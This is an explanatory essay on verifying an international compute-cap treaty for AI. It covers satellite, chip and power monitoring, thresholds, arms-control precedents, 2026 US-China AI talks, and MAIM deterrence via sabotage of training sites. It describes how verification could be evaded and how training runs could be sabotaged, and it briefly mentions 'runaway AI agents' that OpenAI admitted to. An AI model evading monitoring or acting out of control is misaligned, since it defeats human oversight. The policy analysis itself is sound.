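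OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, places the most direct restriction on publishing about internal models. Transluce's staff were due to begin a six-week pilot in early December, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab may not publish results about such models. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the published findings will cover only models that OpenAI has already released.

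## Can a treaty on AI be monitored by watching data centers?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and negotiated what those evaluators could publish. Rival governments that signed a treaty on AI would each want better evidence than that. Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban all training runs above a certain number of FLOP, called a compute threshold. Each can already buy satellite images of the other's largest sites, but whether those images would be enough to check compliance depends mostly on how low the threshold is.

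### What a monitor has to check

A monitor would have to find all the large sites, account for the chips, and check what the known sites are doing.

Satellites are useful for finding data centers, at least those above about 10 megawatts (MW) that nobody is trying to hide. Monitors can also use them to check a government's declarations. If the government lists a site at 50 MW but the building has chillers for 200 MW, monitors have good reason to ask for a visit.

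Chipmakers' records show how many chips exist and who bought them, but someone still has to confirm that the chips are where the buyers say. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do this. The simpler way is for inspectors to visit a data center, count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure none leave. In the more sophisticated method, each chip proves its location by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. The chip signs its answers with a secret number called a private key. Anyone who extracted the key could send the same answers from somewhere else, so this method probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with.

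To check what a known site is doing, a monitor needs access to the inside or at least to the power supply. One approach is compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the monitor verifies as much of it as possible and looks at the remainder:

unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours − verified chip-hours

If the remainder is too small for a prohibited run, the site passes. Satellite images provide only a rough check on the total.

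### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, contains the most detailed plan for combining these tools. The plan covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and it assumes that a state may be determined to cheat. It has six layers of verification, each of which, if fully developed, should be able to verify compliance without the others.

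| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems; owners may have to replace existing chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate total computing, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
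| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely, and have a reason to | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and interception | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues list satellite images among the less robust methods that could supplement the six layers. This is fair for their purpose, since an image can't show whether a declared site is complying with the treaty.

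The first three layers in the table need equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet or that nobody has thoroughly tested. Baker and colleagues expect that a violator could get around these layers until much more research is done. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

Using several layers helps even if each one is mediocre. If each of the six had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a violation, they would all miss it only once in 64 times. But the layers that rely on people aren't fully independent. A government that confined a project to a few loyal employees would weaken both the whistleblower program and the interviews, and would probably hinder its rivals' intelligence gathering too. If those three layers always failed together, the chance of missing the violation would rise to one in 16.

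Scher and Thiergart judge that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. They also consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, whereas Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these would be.

Among the technical methods, Scher and Thiergart particularly liked limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 might have fast links to one another but only a very slow link to the outside. Users could still get their answers, because a million tokens of text take up about 32 million bits. Sending a trillion 16-bit weights once takes half a million times as many bits, so the group couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit the hardware but wouldn't have to see any code, and Scher and Thiergart thought small changes to existing technology would probably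 be enough.

They estimated that engineers could design and test one version of another device, a secure processor called a FlexHEG, in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. A FlexHEG can record what is in a chip's memory or control which other chips that chip communicates with. Its enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tried to open it.

They were less hopeful about repeating part of a site's declared work elsewhere, because that requires a data center that both governments trust with their secrets. They also expected it to be difficult to identify what chips are doing from power readings. The 2026 experiments described earlier are more encouraging on that point, but they used simulations or a single chip. Scher and Thiergart thought that the vast majority of methods needed years of research, and that letting inspectors in could often make up for technology that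 wasn't ready.

### How low is the limit?

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Later proposals for limiting training runs set the cap anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range.

The lowest proposed limit on training compute is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it worldwide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they think a limit that is too high would be much worse than one that is too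 low. Al Ramiah and colleagues have proposed 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues, and separately the physicist Anthony Aguirre, have proposed 10²⁷.

The table shows how much this choice matters. It gives the time a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would need to reach each limit, using the training-time formula at 40 percent utilization. It also gives the smallest site that could reach each limit in 90 days, allowing one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

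| Limit (FLOP) | Time with 10,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.5 days | 160 | 0.16 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 15 days | 1,600 | 1.6 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 4 years | 160,000 | 160 MW |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the times would be roughly twice as long.

With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, satellites could do much of the monitoring. Anyone who wanted to exceed the limit within a few months would need a site about 16 times as large as the smallest that satellites can reliably find, or several large sites working together. A smaller hidden site would take years, which would give inspectors and informants more time to find it.

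A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far too low for satellites to monitor. One Nvidia NVL72 rack, a single metal cabinet equivalent to about 180 H100s, could exceed it in under three months. MIRI's draft therefore relies on controlling chips and monitoring any cluster above the 16-H100 limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, though they could pass 10²² in about nine days. To find existing chips, governments would use chipmakers' records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, informants and inspections.

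A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to monitor than one of 10²⁴, but it restricts much less. No model with a published compute estimate has reached it, not even Grok 4, so as far as outsiders know it would not yet have stopped anyone. The lower limit would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, which used more than three times that much compute on a cluster drawing about 3 MW.

A low limit also makes declared sites harder to check. In a 30-day month, Colossus 2 can provide about 800 million H100-hours. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 350 million, so a monitor could rule out such a run for that month by verifying 56 percent of the site's work. To rule out a run of 10²⁵, the monitor would have to verify 99.6 percent, and for 10²⁴ about 99.96 percent. If the operator could spread a run over several months, the monitor would have to verify an even larger share each month.

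### What earlier treaties left out

Arms control offers some evidence on how much governments can verify from a distance. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missile launchers. Each side checked the other by national technical means, chiefly satellite photographs, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal launchers from them. Counting launchers rather than warheads made the agreement much easier to verify, because missile silos are large, easy to recognize and fixed in place.

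Later treaties covered things that were harder to see, so they needed inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned many missiles that were carried on trucks. It let each side inspect the other's bases and station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for years.

The negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests went worse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the two sides still disagreed about inspections in early 1963. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about how inspectors would work and what the treaty should say. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

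The numbers three and seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept and how much spying it would risk in return, not results from seismology. Opponents of a complete ban could also point to a real way of cheating, which was to set off the explosion in an underground cavity large enough to weaken the signal. How practical that was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so opponents could stress the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Daley expects the same argument over AI, with opponents citing every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the treaty.

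A data center, like a missile silo, can be seen from outside, but it is hard to tell what it is being used for. Daley uses fermenters to explain why biological weapons are so hard to monitor for a similar reason. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. The ban on biological weapons still has no permanent international inspectorate, partly because of this difficulty and partly because of ordinary political disputes.

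Negotiators who wanted to rely on satellites could follow the missile treaty and limit what satellites can count. For instance, they might ban sites above 100 MW instead of training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. This rule would be fairly easy to check, but it would also restrict sites that only serve customers, and a company could still link several permitted sites for one large run. Negotiators could instead follow the test ban and limit runs only at giant sites. At today's efficiency, that would still cover the largest training runs but not runs like DeepSeek's.

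### Objections to a compute treaty

A fixed threshold gets weaker as methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated. After three years, a model that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could then train it in 23 days instead of four years, and the treaty would allow it. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more computation when they answer, without a new training run.

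MIRI's draft lets the parties change the thresholds and also restricts research into better methods. Lowering the thresholds would keep up with progress but push the limits further below what satellites can find. Restrictions on research are even harder to verify because much of it needs few chips, so inspectors would have to depend largely on interviews and whistleblowers. Daley accepts that a threshold won't work forever but defends it as a useful warning sign for the near term, since a large run still needs many chips and a lot of power.

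False alarms would also strain a treaty. The power-reading method described earlier, set to a strict standard, raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at sites with no large training run. At that rate, the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would produce about one false alarm a week. With Washington's 1963 figure of seven inspections a year, inspectors could check about one in seven. The treaty would need a quicker and cheaper way to settle most alarms, such as asking the operator for records of a particular hour.

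But records contain trade secrets. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a company has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The answers could also reveal how the company trains its models, how quickly a country can gather computing power, and which buildings are used for intelligence work. A rival could store the data and analyze it years later with better AI. Daley's main argument is that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying shares less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The other government then demands more access, which increases the fear of spying.

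Daley's partial answer is what he calls filterability, designing the monitoring to answer the treaty question without revealing other information. The inspected government should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. With a similar aim, Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides have examined and that analyze the data confidentially. Researchers have reduced this kind of leakage in six limited tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture whether filtering would work against a hostile state.

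Military sites are especially difficult because a government is unlikely to let a rival examine the computers its armed forces use, but exempting them could defeat the treaty. An exempt site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day and a half, and 10²⁷ in five months. The two sides might agree to let inspectors count a military site's chips without seeing the work. Each would have to assume that the other was using all of them for prohibited training, so the agreement would need a low limit on the number of exempt chips.

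Monitors may detect a violation too late to stop it. At the 10²⁴ threshold, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a prohibited run over a weekend, before inspectors set out. Once the developer has copied the weights, closing the site no longer removes the model. Daley writes that a regime that finds a violation only at this stage "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious site, and penalties agreed in advance. At 10²⁷, the violator would usually need months of training as well as the time to build the site, so other governments would have a better chance to respond.

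Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which each country declares its large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, but doesn't have to stop them. He thinks both might accept this if they want to avoid surprises and neither expects a small lead to last. A country that expected a permanent advantage from reaching powerful AI first would have little reason to join. MIRI admits that its own stricter agreement would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. It still prefers this to a race toward superintelligence, which it thinks would probably end in disaster, but acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

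### The diplomacy of 2026

The United States and China held a first round of AI talks in September 2026, led by the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced both and said the next round of talks would be in November. The White House described much the same agreement but called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

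The incident channel is the closest of these measures to monitoring, though each side would report only what it chose to. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would convince the other that an attack by runaway AI agents, like those OpenAI had admitted to, wasn't deliberate. It also quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked what counts as an incident and who would answer on each side.

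Bessent said before the November summit that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange might help them agree on which abilities are dangerous, but neither would learn from it what the other was training.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced an agreement on "joint guardrails" but didn't say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

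Bessent gave one more specific result, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI shouldn't start a major military operation on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, and satellites would be useless for it, because a rule about who approves an attack has no effect on a building's size, power supply or cooling.

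udn gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue. Neither government seems to have published an account of it.

AI company employees pressed for stronger limits in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump, however, said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to hold talks, but considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

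The two governments were also still fighting over chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese customers through data centers abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump said after the summit that he wouldn't let American companies build data centers outside the United States. If he carried this out, more of the world's chips would end up in one country, and a treaty would need the consent of fewer governments. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that export controls help monitoring by concentrating chips in fewer places. But such measures also give China less reason to open its sites to American inspectors.

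As of December 2026, no government appears to have accepted foreign monitoring of its training sites. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

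## Does being visible make training sites easier to attack?

A government that can't get a treaty could still threaten to wreck its rival's training sites, and satellite images would show it where they are. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on this threat. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

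Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the idea that a state trying to dominate the world through superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without the other destroying it in return. Rivals would have reason to sabotage the project whether or not they expected it to succeed, because success would leave them at the winner's mercy and failure might release an AI that nobody controls.

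Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps that begins with spying on developers' messages and phones. The next steps are stealing the weights and covertly damaging training runs, for example by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable, so the victim might attribute the damage to bad luck. The later steps are open cyberattacks on cooling or power, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

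### What the threat requires

For MAIM to work, a rival must be able to

1. see the project,
2. judge how close it is to a dangerous result,
3. disable it, and
4. convince its owner that the threat is serious.

The size of the buildings makes the project easy to spot. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state project in an American desert would be "easily observed by satellite". They also claim that satellites can easily find undeclared data centers, but that is too optimistic for sites below about 10 MW or sites that a government is hiding.

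Buildings are much less useful for judging how close the project is. An image can show roughly when a site will start up and how much computation it could do, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose a different danger sign, an "intelligence recursion" in which AIs do AI research entirely by themselves. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. A company could start such a recursion without changing the building.

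In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that needs few chips, much as most of them missed DeepSeek's progress. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. That is a fair point, but misjudging a project does more harm under a policy of sabotaging threatening ones.

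### Objections and replies

Critics most often object that MAIM has no clear red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear strike is a single event, but a developer can add chips and lengthen its training runs gradually, so that no one step seems worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that governments couldn't monitor the red lines anyway.

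Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the power grid. If talking fails, a state can use mild sabotage to signal that its rival has gone too far. The grid is a weak comparison, though, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while automated research can grow gradually and out of sight, as it did at Anthropic until the company published its figures. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that a full recursion might take only days or weeks, which would be too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years.

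Another objection is that the work can move to other sites. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Destroying Colossus 2 would remove less than 6 percent of the world's AI computing, even by the older count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. By the training-time formula, New Carlisle could then repeat Grok 4's run in about nine days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development still depends on large, hot buildings and on a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. Their point about supply is stronger than their point about buildings, because a country can shift work between existing sites but can't quickly replace lost chips.

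Weights are even easier to move. A trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes, which fit on an ordinary hard drive. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, expects developers to keep backups and doubts that a few months of delay would achieve much. An attack would destroy the chips and any progress since the last backup, but the model would survive. A rival that can steal the weights also has less reason to attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that if China could keep stealing American weights, the United States might never get far enough ahead to threaten it, although China might lack the chips to make full use of what it stole.

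Hendrycks and Khoja don't directly answer the point about backups, but they argue more generally that sabotage can be useful without stopping superintelligence, because a developer has to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods. This claim is more modest than the original paper's claim that a state could expect its rivals to disable a project they considered unacceptably dangerous.

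The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's progress and liable to misread it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an attempt to dominate the world is the real aggression and that sabotage is self-defense. They also want governments to agree in advance on a series of escalating responses, so that no one mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. But the victim decides whether to retaliate, and it may not accept that the attack was self-defense.

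Delaney has estimated how likely the whole mechanism is to work, taking China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. In that case, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then another 60 percent that the United States would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

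The numbers are personal guesses, but they show how the threat could fail even if every step is more likely than not.

### Drones over the Gulf

There seems to be no public case of a state physically attacking a data center to stop an AI project. But in 2026 Iran showed how easily a state can disable data centers.

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers. AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a facility in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) reported structural damage and loss of power. Kahn (2026) reported that water used to fight the fires caused more damage and that the outages affected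 banking and payments.

The attack's effects lasted for months. A *Wall Street Journal* story, carried by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, reported in mid-September that a facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline. On 15 September AWS said it couldn't recover data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three zones in the Emirates. It was still trying to restore the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) adds that a second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. AWS had built backup capacity into the region, but the damage exceeded what the region was designed to handle.

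A few drones closed Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain for more than half a year. But according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, AWS said most of its customers in the Emirates had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. This supports both sides of the argument about MAIM, because the attack disabled the data centers but much of the work moved elsewhere. A large training run would be harder to move than a banking app, because few other sites have enough spare chips.

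The attacks are weak evidence about whether a state would start a war over AI, because Iran was already at war and the AWS facilities were ordinary cloud data centers. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain facility was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

### Exposure at home and abroad

Large training sites would be easier targets than the buildings Iran hit because they are bigger. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes data centers as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. An attacker can take a large cluster offline without reaching the chips by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators. At most sites, much of this equipment is outdoors.

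A site's exposure to attack also depends on its location. Sites in Texas and Abu Dhabi are equally easy to photograph, but Iran can reach Abu Dhabi with cheap drones. In May 2025 President Trump watched Emirati leaders present plans for a 5-gigawatt complex there. OpenAI was to take 1 gigawatt, which would cost at least $50 billion by the *Journal*'s figure. In September 2026 OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease, according to people familiar with the matter. By then Iran had sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles toward the Emirates.

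Brookings lists other risks of building abroad, such as host governments demanding data or gaining leverage over American decisions. An agreement with the host can limit some of these risks, but it can't guarantee the physical safety of the computers.

### Reassurance or a countdown

Visibility can calm the fear that a rival has a hidden lead, the same kind of fear that drove the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments. American analysts can get some of the same reassurance from Huawei's campus in Horinger, which has far less computing power than Colossus 2.

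Chinese analysts looking at Colossus 2 learn that they are behind, which is less reassuring. Still, Mazarr writes that most reports on Chinese official thinking find no sense of an approaching strategic defeat. China's apparent calm about the American buildup so far is only weak evidence that visibility is safe, because Chinese leaders may not yet believe that superintelligence is near.

If a rival came to believe that a training site could produce a decisive weapon, being able to see the site could encourage an early attack. The rival can watch construction and see when the site is close to opening. It may want to attack before training starts, because afterward the developer could copy the weights elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the pursuit of a decisive weapon could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes".

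The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but didn't do it. Israel bombed Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, but only after obtaining photographs from inside. Evidence of the reactor's purpose made it a target, so an openly declared superintelligence project would run a greater risk of attack than a commercial site of the same size.

The other evidence for a countdown comes from models and games. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round of the model, each sabotages the other. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a simulation game in which players represent governments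 and companies in an AI race. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop whoever is ahead. Real governments would have much more to lose than the players, so the game is better evidence that they would be tempted to attack than that they would do it.

### Bury it, spread it out or build it elsewhere

Emirati officials have suggested building data centers underground and placing drone defenses near them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. A site that takes two years, like Stargate Abilene, would instead take six to ten, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the owner would struggle to add many more chips later. Brookings considers stronger buildings, jamming and air defenses possible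 but expensive. These defenses might not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones or protect the power supply.

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather leave the sites vulnerable, so they want governments to agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. They also want the sites built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Mazarr prefers nearly the opposite. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but also to hide, disperse and defend their equipment so that a first strike would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry resilient rather than trying to win or restrict the race. These plans would reduce the temptation to strike, but they would also make rivals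 somewhat less reassured. A rival would find it harder to measure computing power spread over many small buildings, and might take the hiding and fortifying as preparation for a bid for dominance.

Companies can also run training and inference at different sites. Brookings notes that inference benefits from being near users, while training can take place almost anywhere. A company could therefore train its models in the United States and serve foreign customers from smaller sites abroad. An attack on one of those smaller sites would interrupt service but leave the training site intact, although the copies of the model weights abroad could still be stolen.
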